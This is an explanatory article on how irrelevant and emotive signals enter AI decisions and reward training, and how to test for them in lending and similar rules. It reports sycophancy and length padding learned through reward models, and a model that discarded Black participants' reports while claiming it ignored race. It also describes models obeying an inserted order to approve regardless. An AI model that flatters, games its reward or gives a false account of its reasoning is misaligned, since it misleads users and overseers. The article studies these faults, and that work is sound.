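# Keeping irrelevant and emotive signals out of AI decisions and reward training

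## What an irrelevant signal is and where it enters an AI system

Organisations use language models, programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece, to screen job applicants, advise on loans, mark essays and rate the answers of other models. Such decisions usually have a rule, written or understood, about what may count. A lender may consider an applicant's income and credit history but not their race. An examiner should mark an essay without considering the pupil's mark from last term. Information that must not affect the outcome under the rule is an *excluded signal*, and the information that may affect it makes up the *admissible facts*. Many excluded signals are attributes of a person, such as race or gender. Others are *emotive signals*, content that arouses pity, anger, disgust or the pleasure of being flattered without changing any admissible fact. A model can respond to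 an excluded signal even if nobody intended it to, and it can learn to do so during training, long before it makes its first decision.

### A definition

Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, tested whether hardship stories sway language models in decisions that follow explicit rules, and the definition they set up for that purpose works for other signals too. Let x stand for the admissible facts of a case and n for the signal that the rule excludes. The rule is a function f\* that assigns one correct decision, say "approve" or "deny", to every x. Because n does not appear in f\*, changing n cannot change the correct decision. The model, however, receives both parts in its prompt. Write M(x, n) for the probabilities it then gives to the possible decisions. The model treats n as irrelevant if

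M(x, n₀) = M(x, n₁)

for any two versions n₀ and n₁ of the signal, while x stays fixed. Two inputs that are identical except for the excluded signal form a *counterfactual pair*, so the condition amounts to equal treatment of every such pair. The equation compares probabilities because a model can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, and a single changed answer may be chance.

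In one of Chun and Elkins's cases, a homeowner wants to refinance a mortgage. The rule requires a FICO score (a credit score common among American lenders) of at least 680, and the applicant has 672, so the right answer is to deny. In one version of the prompt, the applicant vividly describes insecure housing and personal danger. Another version has a passage of about the same length on an unrelated subject, such as a botanical garden. A model that meets the condition denies the application with the same probability in both. Chun and Elkins then raise the score to 700, and now the model should approve. This checks that a model indifferent to n still responds to x, since a model that denied everybody would satisfy the equation but be useless.

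A signal is irrelevant here if the rule for the decision excludes it, even if it helps predict the outcome. Race may well correlate with missed payments in a lender's records for historical reasons, but a lender who must not use race still has to treat it as irrelevant.

The definition also assumes that someone can separate x from n, which is easier in an experiment than in practice. A hardship story may mention a lost job, which bears on whether the applicant can repay. Chun and Elkins kept such facts out of their stories, but real applicants do not write that way. The reverse problem is a *proxy cue*, a permitted detail from which a reader can infer an excluded signal, as when the name of a college suggests the applicant's race. Suppose a model marks down graduates of historically Black colleges. Changing only the stated race on the form will not change the decision, because the college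 is part of x and x has not changed. The equation therefore holds even though race is affecting the outcome.

### The blinded baseline

If a model's decision does not depend on which version of the signal is in its input, it should not depend on whether the signal is there at all. A model's *blinded baseline* is the decision it gives when the excluded signal is absent from its input. This baseline supplies a standard even where nobody has written down f\*, which is usually the case in hiring. Although nobody can compute the correct answer to "should we interview this person?", anyone with access to the model can find out what it would have answered without the applicant's gender in its input.

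Christian and Mazor (2026) built their experiments on this comparison in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They took 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion, and wrote a version of each for every combination of two genders and four racial groups, which made 520 prompts. They also wrote 65 baseline prompts that did not mention race or gender and used "they" instead of "he" or "she". They measured each response in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". Zero means the two answers are equally likely, and a positive number means the model is more likely to say yes.

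The responses differed from the baseline by an average of 1.34 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, and 3.85 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Both models are old by now, but the numbers show the rough size of the effect. If the blinded model is evenly split, a shift of 1.34 towards yes raises the probability of "yes" from 50 to about 79 percent, and a shift of 3.85 raises it to about 98 percent.

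An irrelevant signal can shift a model's decisions from the baseline without creating a gap between groups. Suppose a model approves 80 percent of men and 80 percent of women, but only 60 percent of equally qualified applicants whose gender it cannot see. Comparing men with women would show no difference, even though mentioning gender changes decisions. Qwen showed a similar effect in the experiment. Its answers were more favourable on average when it saw race and gender information than when it did not, and they also differed between groups.

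This standard is mostly out of reach for people. A manager who has read the name on an application cannot judge the application again as if they had not, so, as Christian and Mazor point out, nobody can establish that a particular human decision was biased. But a model can judge the same case twice, with and without the signal, and carry nothing over from the first run to the second.

The baseline shows what the model does without the signal, but that may still be wrong because a blinded model can misread a credit score or follow a proxy cue. Cutting a paragraph to remove the signal also shortens the prompt, and length alone might change the answer. Chun and Elkins therefore compared their hardship stories with neutral passages within 10 percent of the same length, instead of with prompts that simply omitted the stories.

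### Three points of entry

The most visible place for a signal to enter is the prompt of a model that is making a decision. For example, an employer pastes a CV and a cover letter into a model and asks whether to invite the applicant. The letter mentions that she has been nursing a dying parent. The model computes its answer from everything in the prompt, and an ordinary prompt has no way to mark a sentence so that the model reads it but gives it no weight. The sentence influences only that decision, and the employer can remove its influence by deleting it and asking again in a new session.

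An irrelevant signal in a model's training data lasts longer than one in a single input. Suppose a firm trains a model on ten years of its own hiring files, and its managers preferred men for warehouse jobs. The model learns to prefer men without being told to, because training rewards it for reproducing the old decisions and gender helps predict them. So do cues such as a women's football team on the CV or a few years away from work. The preference is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and affects how the model judges any new application that contains one of those cues, even if the word "female" has been removed.

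The last place irrelevant signals can enter, and the hardest to see from outside, is the scores that a model is trained to raise. For example, a user asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a carpet and gets two answers to compare. Both recommend the same treatment, but one opens by praising the question and is twice as long, and the user picks that one. If enough users do the same, flattery and length will earn the model a higher score, even though neither helps remove the stain.

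Such choices usually affect the model's behaviour through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Developers start with a model that can already answer questions and have it write two or more answers to each of many prompts. People say which answer they prefer, and the labelled pairs are the *preference data*. The developers then train a second model, the *reward model*, to give answers numerical scores so that preferred answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. In the most common version, if answer A scores r(A) and answer B scores r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the labels as well as possible. Finally, the developers score new answers from the answering model, now called the *policy*, with the reward model and adjust the policy to make high-scoring answers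 more likely. Usually they also penalise it for drifting too far from the model they started with.

The labels record which answer a person chose but not why. Suppose that people who compare two equally good answers choose the longer one 60 percent of the time. The reward scores that best fit these choices are higher for the longer answer by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. The policy can then gain 0.4 in reward on every question by padding its answers, without making them more accurate. A property that raises an answer's reward without making it better, as length does here, is a *spurious feature*. Flattery seems to have entered chatbots in this way. Christian and Mazor, summarizing earlier work, describe sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with its user regardless of the merits, as an apparent default result of training on user preferences.

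An irrelevant signal can also pass from one point of entry to another. Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often use an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. If the judge's prompt includes an earlier score for an answer, and that score sways the judge, then a signal in the judge's prompt can affect another model's training.

### Jurors, hindsight and the available remedies

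Courts have dealt with a version of this problem for much longer. Under Rule 403 of the American Federal Rules of Evidence (published by U.S. Courts), a judge may exclude even relevant evidence if a danger such as unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. The rule's drafting committee defined unfair prejudice as "an undue tendency to suggest decision on an improper basis", commonly an emotional one, and advised judges to consider whether an instruction to the jury would be enough (note reprinted in Justia's *Rule 403*). *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) pooled 175 tests from 48 studies, with 8,474 participants, and found that evidence jurors had been told to disregard still influenced their verdicts. The paper called the remaining effect small but "quite robust" (quoted in Stetson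 University's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain*, 2025). Jurors may comply better when the judge gives a reason for the instruction.

Later experiments gave mixed results. Engel, Golder and Rahal (2026), in *Who is afraid of the pink elephant?*, found that a wiretapped confession strongly biased verdicts among 1,432 American participants, but they found no clear evidence of bias from prior convictions. Four kinds of instruction and incentive reduced the bias without removing it. One, described in their 2024 working paper of the same name, was a cash bonus for matching the majority verdict of people who had never heard the evidence, so participants were in effect trying to guess a blinded baseline. Sandberg, Neal and O’Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, found that an instruction made no significant difference, but neither did the evidence in their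 mock trial, so the instruction had little to correct. Research on hindsight suggests why guessing the baseline is hard. In Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 experiments, people who knew how an event had turned out overestimated what they would have known beforehand. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication of that study, with 890 participants, and two failures, so it is safer to say that people find it hard to simulate not knowing than that they cannot do it. Christian and Mazor cite further studies in which the difficulty persisted despite explicit instructions or payment, and they report that instructions to ignore a signal are also unreliable for language models.

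Developers and users of AI systems have five main remedies. An *ignore instruction* is a prompt that tells the model to disregard a signal that remains in its input. *Redaction* deletes the signal, or rewrites it neutrally, before the deciding model sees the input. *Concept erasure* alters the vectors (lists of numbers) that the model computes internally from a text, so that a given attribute can no longer be read from them. Developers can also filter the training data to remove the signal or the examples that carry it. Finally, they can change the reward by correcting the preference data or the reward model, so that a spurious feature no longer raises the policy's score.

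## Deciding which signals to exclude

Before a lender or an employer can apply any of these remedies, someone has to decide what the model should disregard. That person should write the decision down, because every later test measures the model against it. An instruction such as "judge applicants fairly" leaves the model to determine which information is relevant.

### Sorting the inputs

A workable procedure has four steps.

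1. List everything the model will receive. This includes the fields of a form, but also staff notes, earlier scores and each separate statement in a letter or CV.
2. For each item, find the part of the decision rule that uses it. It helps to ask whether the correct decision could change if this item changed and everything else stayed the same.
3. Mark the item as admissible if the answer is yes and excluded if it is no. If the answer is yes for one part of the item and no for the rest, mark it as mixed.
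4. Check whether any admissible item reveals an excluded one. *A Framework for Fairer Machine Learning in Organizations* (2020) recommends this check and advises organisations that cannot tell whether a link exists to assume that it does.

Suppose a lender approves a car loan if the applicant's credit score is at least 660 and her monthly debt payments plus car insurance are no more than 40 percent of her income. The lender estimates the cost of insurance from her postcode. One applicant has a score of 690, an income on the form of $3,800 a month, and monthly payments and insurance of $1,100. In an attached letter, she writes that her husband has been in hospital since March and that she has cut her hours to look after their children, so her pay is now $2,400 a month. She adds that her car has broken down and she is terrified of losing her job if she cannot replace it.

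| Input | Does the rule use it? | Category | What the deciding model should receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score | Yes, directly | Admissible | The score |
| Ethnicity, on a monitoring form | No | Excluded | Nothing |
| Hardship letter | Only the change of income | Mixed | The new income and how long it is likely to last |
| Postcode | Only to estimate insurance | Admissible, but a proxy cue for ethnicity | The estimated cost of insurance |

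The letter changes the correct decision. If her income were what the form states, payments and insurance would take 29 percent of it, and the lender should approve the loan. They take 46 percent of her present income, so the lender should refuse. But the letter is also likely to make a sympathetic reader want to approve the loan.

### Mixed signals

A letter, unlike a form, doesn't keep its facts in separate boxes, so cutting sentences can't completely separate the facts from the feeling. When an applicant writes "I have gone down to three days a week because my husband is in hospital", she reports a change of income, the reason for it and a cause for pity in one sentence. The reason is partly admissible too, since a temporary illness suggests that her income may recover.

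The lender could give the model the whole letter. That loses no evidence and needs no extra work, but the lender depends on the model to take in the new income without the fear affecting its decision. The lender could instead drop every letter, which is easy to do consistently and to check. In this case, though, the model would approve a loan based on an income the applicant no longer has. In other cases, dropping the letter would hurt an applicant, such as one who wrote to explain that an old default was the bank's mistake.

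An American lender could break the law by using a system that deletes all explanatory letters to make its decisions fairer. Under Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, a lender that considers credit history must, if the applicant asks, also consider information suggesting that the history misrepresents her creditworthiness (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*).

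Extracting the factual part is usually the best choice. A member of staff or a separate model reads the letter and fills in a short form with the applicant's current income, the date of the change, its expected duration and the supporting documents. The deciding model sees only the form. The extractor still reads the whole letter, though, so an emotional appeal could lead it to record the change as "temporary" when the letter doesn't say how long it will last. Having the extractor answer the same questions for every applicant limits this. Fixed questions work less well when nobody can say in advance which facts will matter, as with a reference for an unusual job. In those cases it may be better to keep the whole text and test how much the irrelevant parts affect the result.

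Regulation B allows lenders to consider some attributes, but only for the facts in them that bear on repayment. Lenders who judge applications case by case, without a statistical scoring system, may consider age only to determine a "pertinent element of creditworthiness". They may not refuse somebody for being 60, but they may take into account that a young applicant with a short employment record has probably only just started work. A lender may also consider how long an applicant on public assistance will remain eligible for it, but must judge this from her actual circumstances and not from statistics about people on benefits.

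### When exclusion discards the evidence

A model that tries not to use an attribute may also lose the information that came with it. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) measured this loss with a guessing game in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*. One urn holds mostly red chips and another mostly blue ones, and a language model judges which urn the chips are coming from. The model sees one chip, then another participant reports the colour of a second. The report is truthful 80 percent of the time, but the model does not know this. It rates the participant's reliability from 0 to 1 and weighs the report accordingly.

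A participant with a reliability of 0.5 is as likely to be wrong as right, so their report is worthless. Suppose 70 percent of the chips in the red urn and 30 percent of those in the blue urn are red, and both urns are equally likely at the start. A report of "red" from someone who is right 80 percent of the time should raise the probability of the red urn to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62 percent. If the model puts the reliability at 0.5 instead, the probability stays at 50 percent. Arnold and colleagues count such an answer as a discarded report. The models often gave exactly 0.5 but almost never a figure just above it, which suggests that they were declining to judge the participant rather than expressing strong distrust.

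The experiment ran 6,600 sessions on ten configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models, varying only the description of the participant. With no description, the model discarded the report in 13 percent of sessions. It discarded 17 percent of reports from a white elementary-school boy and 77 percent of those from a Black one. Each configuration ran 30 sessions per description, and these percentages match 4, 5 and 23 sessions out of 30, so they probably come from a single configuration and show an extreme case.

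In a larger comparison that pooled 150 sessions for each race, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at high reasoning effort discarded 46 percent of reports from Black participants and 9 percent from white participants. The descriptions also varied by gender, but Arnold and colleagues used gender as a control and give no separate rate for it in their main results. Models discarded more reports when given even an irrelevant detail, such as being left-handed, than when given no description.

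Other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5 never discarded a report, and Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded about three-quarters of the reports from each group. GPT-5.6 Terra at low effort discarded 47 percent of white participants' reports and 35 percent of the other group's. The study shows that a model can lose evidence this way, but a lender would have to test its own model to know whether it does.

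An ordinary audit could easily miss the problem. When Luna did assess participants, its average trust score was slightly higher for Black participants (0.85) than for white ones (0.81), so an auditor who left out the discarded reports would find a small bias in favour of Black participants. If each discarded report counts as 0.5, the averages become 0.69 for Black participants and 0.78 for white ones. Luna's explanations also sounded impartial. It gave a Black professor a score of 0.5 after writing that it "does not adjust reliability based on the participant's race, gender, or profession".

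Telling the model to treat the description as irrelevant did not make it use the evidence again. It discarded between 63 and 93 percent of reports from every group, including participants with no description. Feedback worked better. Arnold and colleagues had models play twelve rounds with the same participant, scored the models' estimates of reliability, and showed them after each round whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, the gap in trust between Black and white participants was below 0.02 in four of five configurations. A lender cannot easily give a model this kind of feedback, because it may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

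The game is artificial, and 0.5 is a defensible answer about a stranger with no track record, but giving that answer five times as often about Black strangers is much harder to defend. The prompt's definition of 0.5 as "no information" may have encouraged models to use it. Without the definition, models discarded fewer reports, but the gap remained, at 27 percent versus 3 percent.

The written rule for the car loan should therefore list what to keep as well as what to exclude. It should include both "do not consider ethnicity" and "use the applicant's stated income, whoever she is". The lender can then check that a change in income affects the decision equally for applicants of every ethnicity.

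### Proxy cues

The postcode is a proxy cue because in many cities it is a good indication of who lives there. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives location as an example of a feature that lets a model use demographics implicitly. Names are also proxy cues. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) explains that an algorithm can recover a person's gender from their name.

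One way to look for proxy cues is to train a simple model to predict an excluded attribute, such as ethnicity, from the admissible inputs. If the model does better than guessing from the overall proportions, at least one input contains information about the attribute. The test should cover combinations of inputs, since a first name, a postcode and a school may predict ethnicity much better together than any of them does alone.

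The lender cannot drop every input that the check turns up. Income and credit scores may also differ between ethnic groups, but the lender needs them to judge an application. It makes more sense to ask what information the rule requires from each input and whether something less revealing would provide it. In the car loan, the postcode matters only because it affects the cost of insurance, so the lender could use an estimate of that cost instead. An estimate of $140 a month reveals less than the postcode because it fits many neighbourhoods rather than one. The estimate may still correlate with ethnicity, so the substitution weakens the cue without removing it.

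### Whether to know the attribute

The simplest policy is called *fairness through unawareness*. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) defines an algorithm as fair in this sense if it does not explicitly use protected attributes, which are traits such as race or sex that should not be grounds for discrimination. Many researchers consider this insufficient, mainly because other inputs can act as proxies for those traits. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) adds that race-blind practices have coexisted with documented discrimination in housing, credit and criminal justice.

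The best argument for unawareness is that it gives each applicant a guarantee that others can check. If ethnicity is not in the input, the model cannot treat two otherwise identical applications differently because of the applicants' ethnicity. A model that sees the attribute and is supposed to use it only for good purposes offers no comparable guarantee. Unawareness also means the organisation does not have to collect data that could leak or later be used for another purpose, a risk that falls most heavily on the people the policy is meant to protect.

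The best argument against excluding group membership is that an admissible fact can predict different outcomes in different groups. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) shows that hiding group membership from a bank can therefore leave both groups and the bank worse off. For example, a bank might need a repayment rate of 80 percent to break even and have applicants from two groups of equal size, with half of each group changing jobs often. In the first group, 90 percent of frequent job-changers repay their loans, perhaps because they work in a trade where skilled people move around, and only 10 percent of the others do. In the second group, these rates are reversed. If the bank cannot see the groups, it finds a repayment rate of 50 percent among both frequent job-changers and everyone else, so it lends to nobody. If it can see them, it lends to the half of each group that has a 90 percent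 repayment rate.

This extreme example proves only that such losses are possible. A bank could often avoid them by collecting a better fact, in this case the applicant's trade, instead of the group. A second reason to know the attribute applies much more widely. An organisation that has no record of ethnicity will struggle to find out whether its decisions depend on proxies for it. *A Framework for Fairer Machine Learning in Organizations* criticises firms on these grounds when they delete the protected column without checking further.

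A lender can keep ethnicity out of the deciding model's input and still give it to the people who test the model, so the two sides conflict less than they seem to. This keeps the guarantee to applicants and lets the testers look for proxies. It does not recover the loss in the job-changing example, which would require using the attribute in the decision, and it does not remove the privacy risk.

### Two legal rules

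American credit law favors unawareness in the decision itself. Under Regulation B, a creditor generally "shall not consider race, color, religion, national origin, or sex" in any aspect of a credit transaction. The creditor also may not consider an applicant's refusal to state them. So the bank in the example above could not lawfully use race to interpret a history of changing jobs, even if everyone would gain. The rule does allow for testing, since it mentions information that creditors may use only to test themselves.

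In April 2026, the CFPB removed the long-standing "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a neutral practice could be unlawful if it had a discriminatory effect and the lender could not justify the practice. The CFPB argued in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that the Act contains no language about effects. Under the amended rule, neutral criteria are a problem only if they function as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals". A lender whose model has learned to infer ethnicity from postcodes without anyone intending it is therefore less exposed under Regulation B than before. For home loans, claims based on effects are still possible under the Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court has held.

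The amended rule took effect on 21 July 2026, and a challenge by fair-housing groups and others will not be fully briefed until January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*. Two more organisations sued in October, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers' announcement, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). A lender that wants its written list to remain valid whichever side wins should keep checking for proxy cues.

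The EU's AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems, the companies that develop them or put them on the market, to process especially sensitive data to find and correct bias. This includes data on ethnic origin, religion and health, but not gender or age. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that provision with a broader one, Article 4a. The new provision also covers deployers, such as a bank that uses a model bought from someone else, and systems that are not high-risk.

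An organisation may process sensitive data to correct bias only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must record why it needed the data, limit access to them, and must not pass them to other parties. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. The article allows the newly covered organisations to process these data but does not require them to test for bias. The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) objected to that balance while the change was still a proposal. It wanted stronger duties on developers and users of AI systems, and called easier processing of sensitive data "especially dangerous" for groups that already face discrimination.

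## Testing whether emotive or irrelevant material changes a decision

A lender that has written down what its model should disregard can test whether the model does so by giving it invented cases and changing one detail at a time. Such tests are cheap. Chun and Elkins paid $5.35 for the 16,564 answers in their main experiment. The hard part is choosing what to compare, because a bad comparison can make a harmless passage look like a source of bias or hide a real effect.

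### Building the test

Suppose the car lender, which requires a credit score of at least 660, wants to know whether pleas for sympathy sway its model. It invents an applicant who has a score of 640 but meets every other condition, and writes three versions of her case.

| Version | Credit score | Added passage | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotive | 640 | She describes her fear and shame and begs for help | Refuse |
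| Neutral | 640 | A passage of the same length about a botanical garden | Refuse |
| Changed evidence | 690 | The same neutral passage | Approve |

The emotive and neutral versions form a counterfactual pair because they differ only in the plea. The third version tests whether the model still responds to the credit score. The plea can mention sleepless nights but not a lost job, which would be relevant to the decision.

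A run with no added passage is also useful, because comparing it with the neutral version shows how much adding text changes the decision by itself. In one experiment described below, this accounted for most of the effect.

The lender needs to test several applicants, including some that the rule accepts and some that it refuses, because a model that already refuses an applicant every time cannot refuse her more often. It also needs several pleas, in case one contains an odd phrase that the model reacts to. Chun and Elkins wrote theirs at three levels of emotional intensity, with a fluent and a fragmented version at each level, which helps to separate the effect of distress from that of eloquence.

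A test of whether tone changes a model's answers can easily go wrong if the prompts differ in more than tone, as they do in *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly — Until It Doesn't* (Bardol, 2025). Bardol put 52 questions to GPT-4 in neutral, positive and negative tones and concluded that the model tends to answer negative questions cheerfully. But while one neutral prompt asks whether coffee improves concentration, the negative version calls the claim dubious and invites the model to agree. A model may go along with this leading question, or push back, without reacting to the user's mood. Bardol also ran each prompt only once and had GPT-4 rate its own answers, and the figures in his summary do not match his tables.

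### Measuring the change

Three numbers are useful here, and they can disagree.

- *Decision drift* is the approval rate with the emotive passage minus the approval rate with the neutral one. If the model approves 34 percent of applicants who plead and 31 percent of the same applicants when they do not, the drift is +3 points.
- The *flip rate* is the share of pairs in which the two decisions differ, in either direction.
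- The *mean absolute shift* is the average size of the change in log-odds, ignoring whether it was up or down.

Drift shows whether pleading helps applicants on the whole, but changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a plea shifts the log-odds of approval for four applicants by +2, −2, +1 and −1. The mean shift is 0, but the mean absolute shift is (2 + 2 + 1 + 1) / 4, or 1.5. If each applicant had a 50 percent chance of approval before the plea, their chances are now 88, 12, 73 and 27 percent. The average is still 50 percent, so the drift is also zero, even though the plea changed two applicants' chances by 38 percentage points.

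The flip rate counts these changes only if they reverse the decision. An applicant whose log-odds of approval fall from 5 to 3 still has a 95 percent chance of getting her loan. The same shift could turn a weaker applicant's approval into a denial.

Chance also produces flips. A model that approves a case with a probability of 50 percent in both versions will give different answers in half of the pairs. If the probability is 90 percent, the answers will still differ in 18 percent of pairs. The lender should therefore run the neutral version twice and measure how often the two answers differ. Random errors also inflate the mean absolute shift if the lender has to estimate the log-odds from repeated answers, because taking absolute values stops positive and negative errors from cancelling. Reading the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly from the model avoids most of this, though not every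 provider reveals them. Developers can use the same pairs to test a reward model by comparing its scores instead of log-odds.

### How many decisions to collect

Small effects take a lot of data to detect. For an approval rate near p, a standard approximation for the number of decisions needed in each version is

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the difference to be detected. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent when there is no effect, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of finding a difference of d if there is one. With an approval rate of 50 percent and a difference of 3 points, n is 0.5 × 7.84 / 0.0009, or about 4,400 decisions with the plea and as many without it. A difference of 10 points takes only about 390. With 20 answers per version, the test can reliably detect nothing smaller than about 44 points.

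This formula treats the two sets of decisions as unrelated. Comparing answers pair by pair can reduce the number needed, often by a lot, because differences between applicants cancel out. Repeating the same cases does not replace testing more of them. A lender that runs nine cases 500 times each will learn a great deal about those nine but may still be wrong about other cases.

If a test finds no significant difference, the effect may be absent or the test may be too small to detect it. To show that an effect is negligible, the lender has to decide before the test how much drift it would tolerate, then check that the whole 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of drifts compatible with the data, lies within that limit. Chun and Elkins chose 3 percentage points either way. For a lender with 100,000 applications a year, that could mean 3,000 decisions, so it might want a stricter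 limit.

### Hardship stories under explicit rules

Chun and Elkins used nine invented cases about loans, grade appeals and priority in an emergency department. A few numbered rules and the admissible facts determined the answer in each case. One was the mortgage application with a credit score of 672 against a threshold of 680. They ran every version 20 times on eight models, ranging from the small open models Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B to GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

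The stories made almost no difference. Across all the models, the drift was −0.1 points, with an interval from −1.7 to +1.4, well inside the 3-point limit. Among matched pairs, 2.9 percent flipped, 88 towards a favourable decision and 106 away from one. More intense stories had no more effect than mild ones. Memory of familiar thresholds does not seem to explain the result, since three of the models were just as steady when the rules used unusual cut-offs, such as a credit score of 723.

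Chun and Elkins also express the effect as Cohen's h, a measure of the distance between two proportions, and get 0.003. For approval rates p₁ and p₂, h is 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂. If the approval rate started at 35 percent, an h of 0.3 would raise it to about 50 percent, while an h of 0.003 would change it by less than a fifth of a percentage point. Chun and Elkins estimate that evidence human jurors have been told to disregard has an effect of 0.30 to 0.45, and conclude that the models were about a hundred times steadier than people. The comparison is loose because they worked out the human figures from published studies, and nobody asked people to judge the same nine cases.

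The results were less consistent in the changed-evidence versions, where the models responded correctly to a decisive new fact 82.2 percent of the time. They did so in at least 97 percent of runs in four financial and medical cases, but in only 44 and 55 percent in two of the grade appeals. If a model often misses a fact that should change its decision, it means little that a sad story does not change the decision either. The finding is therefore more convincing for the loans than for the grade appeals.

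Mistral-7B was the only model whose own interval excluded zero. Its drift of −2.6 points suggested that the stories made it slightly stricter. However, it gave no usable answer to 134 of its 1,080 neutral prompts and only 71 of the emotive ones, and Chun and Elkins calculate that this imbalance could account for the whole gap. Anyone running such a test should count the missing answers for each version of the prompts.

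At least one of the neutral passages is also flawed, because it contains a request to decide strictly according to the rules instead of a description of a garden. Such a reminder would tend to widen the gap between the neutral and emotive versions, so it does not explain why the gap was so small.

### Taking away the explicit warnings

In the main experiment, the prompt labelled the story as inadmissible and told the model to ignore it. The models might have been following that instruction, so Chun and Elkins varied the wording. With the full warning, the drift was −0.4 points. With a milder prompt, which called the story "additional context" and asked for a decision based on the facts and rules, it was −1.1. When the prompt called the story an "applicant statement" and didn't specify how to treat it, the drift was +1.0, with an interval from −2.5 to +4.6. The main text reports this trial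 for all eight models, which fits the number of answers, but the appendix states that it covered only open models.

Even without the warning, the numbered rules still described hardship stories as inadmissible. In a further trial, Chun and Elkins deleted those clauses and placed the story among the admissible facts. The drift was +2.4 points, with an interval from −1.1 to +5.8.

Neither result differs significantly from zero, so there is no evidence that the steadiness depended on being told to ignore the story. Chun and Elkins describe these effects as negligible because the estimates fall within the 3-point limit, but both intervals extend beyond it and are consistent with a drift of 4 or 5 points. These trials had roughly 2,500 to 2,900 answers for each wording, compared with more than 16,000 in the main experiment.

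When Chun and Elkins inserted an order to approve regardless, the overall approval rate rose from 33.8 to 84.8 percent. Seven of the eight models largely complied, and Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted. Stories that another model had written to be as manipulative as possible produced a drift of just +0.6 points (interval −3.6 to +4.8). The reported flip rate in that trial was 43 percent, but the analysis may have matched answers from different cases. If about 35 percent of all answers are approvals, pairing answers at random would give a similar flip rate of about 46 percent.

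In five more cases, on American immigration law, stories had a small but detectable effect, raising favourable decisions by 0.8 points overall, with an interval from 0.4 to 1.1. Accounts of torture and persecution had no effect in a case about the deadline for claiming asylum. For Llama-3-8B alone, however, the rise was 6.1 points, twice the limit that Chun and Elkins had set. An organisation normally uses one model, not the average of eight, so the relevant figure is the one for its own model.

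### Unpleasant scenes before a moral choice

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, found much larger effects with milder material. They took 30 short texts and 30 images from psychologists' collections, which people had rated for pleasantness. A third of each set was positive, a third neutral and a third negative. They left out anything extreme enough to excuse bad behaviour, such as a death in the family. In one of the negative texts, "you" are waiting at a station when a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve. A neutral one describes untangling your hair after a party. The prompt then continues with "Later" and an unrelated moral question.

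Shaw and colleagues ran their main test on MoralChoice, a benchmark in which a model picks one of two actions, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. They looked at choices where one action follows a moral rule and the other breaks it. They calculated p(follow) / (p(follow) + p(break)) from the model's probabilities for the two actions, and averaged over both orders of the options so that a preference for answer "A" could not distort the result. The benchmark has 687 easy scenarios and 680 dilemmas. The percentages below are for the easy scenarios and include a trial in which the researchers used a system prompt to tell the model to ignore morally irrelevant context.

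| Model | No added text | Neutral text | Negative text | Neutral text, told to ignore | Negative text, told to ignore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.2 | 75.7 | 66.5 | 72.1 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.0 | 98.8 | 86.1 | 98.7 | 95.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 | 95.6 | 92.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 98.8 | 99.6 | 98.9 |

The effect was largest in Llama, where the negative texts lowered the probability of the moral action from 96.2 to 66.5 percent. Shaw and colleagues report this as a shift of over 30 percent. But neutral texts lowered it to 75.7 percent, and pleasant ones to 74.7. About 20 of the 30 points therefore come from putting any story before the question, and only about 9 from the story being unpleasant. The comparison with neutral texts is needed to distinguish this result from Qwen's. Neutral texts did not lower Qwen's probability, so its whole drop to 86.1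 percent is due to the content of the negative texts.

GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, moved by about a point. Its results also shifted somewhat on the other two benchmarks, but those changes are hard to attribute to emotion. In one of these benchmarks, the models judged 500 everyday acts as good, acceptable or wrong. Qwen's average probability of answering "wrong" rose from 12 percent with no added text to 17 percent after a neutral text and 33 percent after a negative one. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 29, 35 and 33 percent, so neutral texts raised the probability more than negative ones did.

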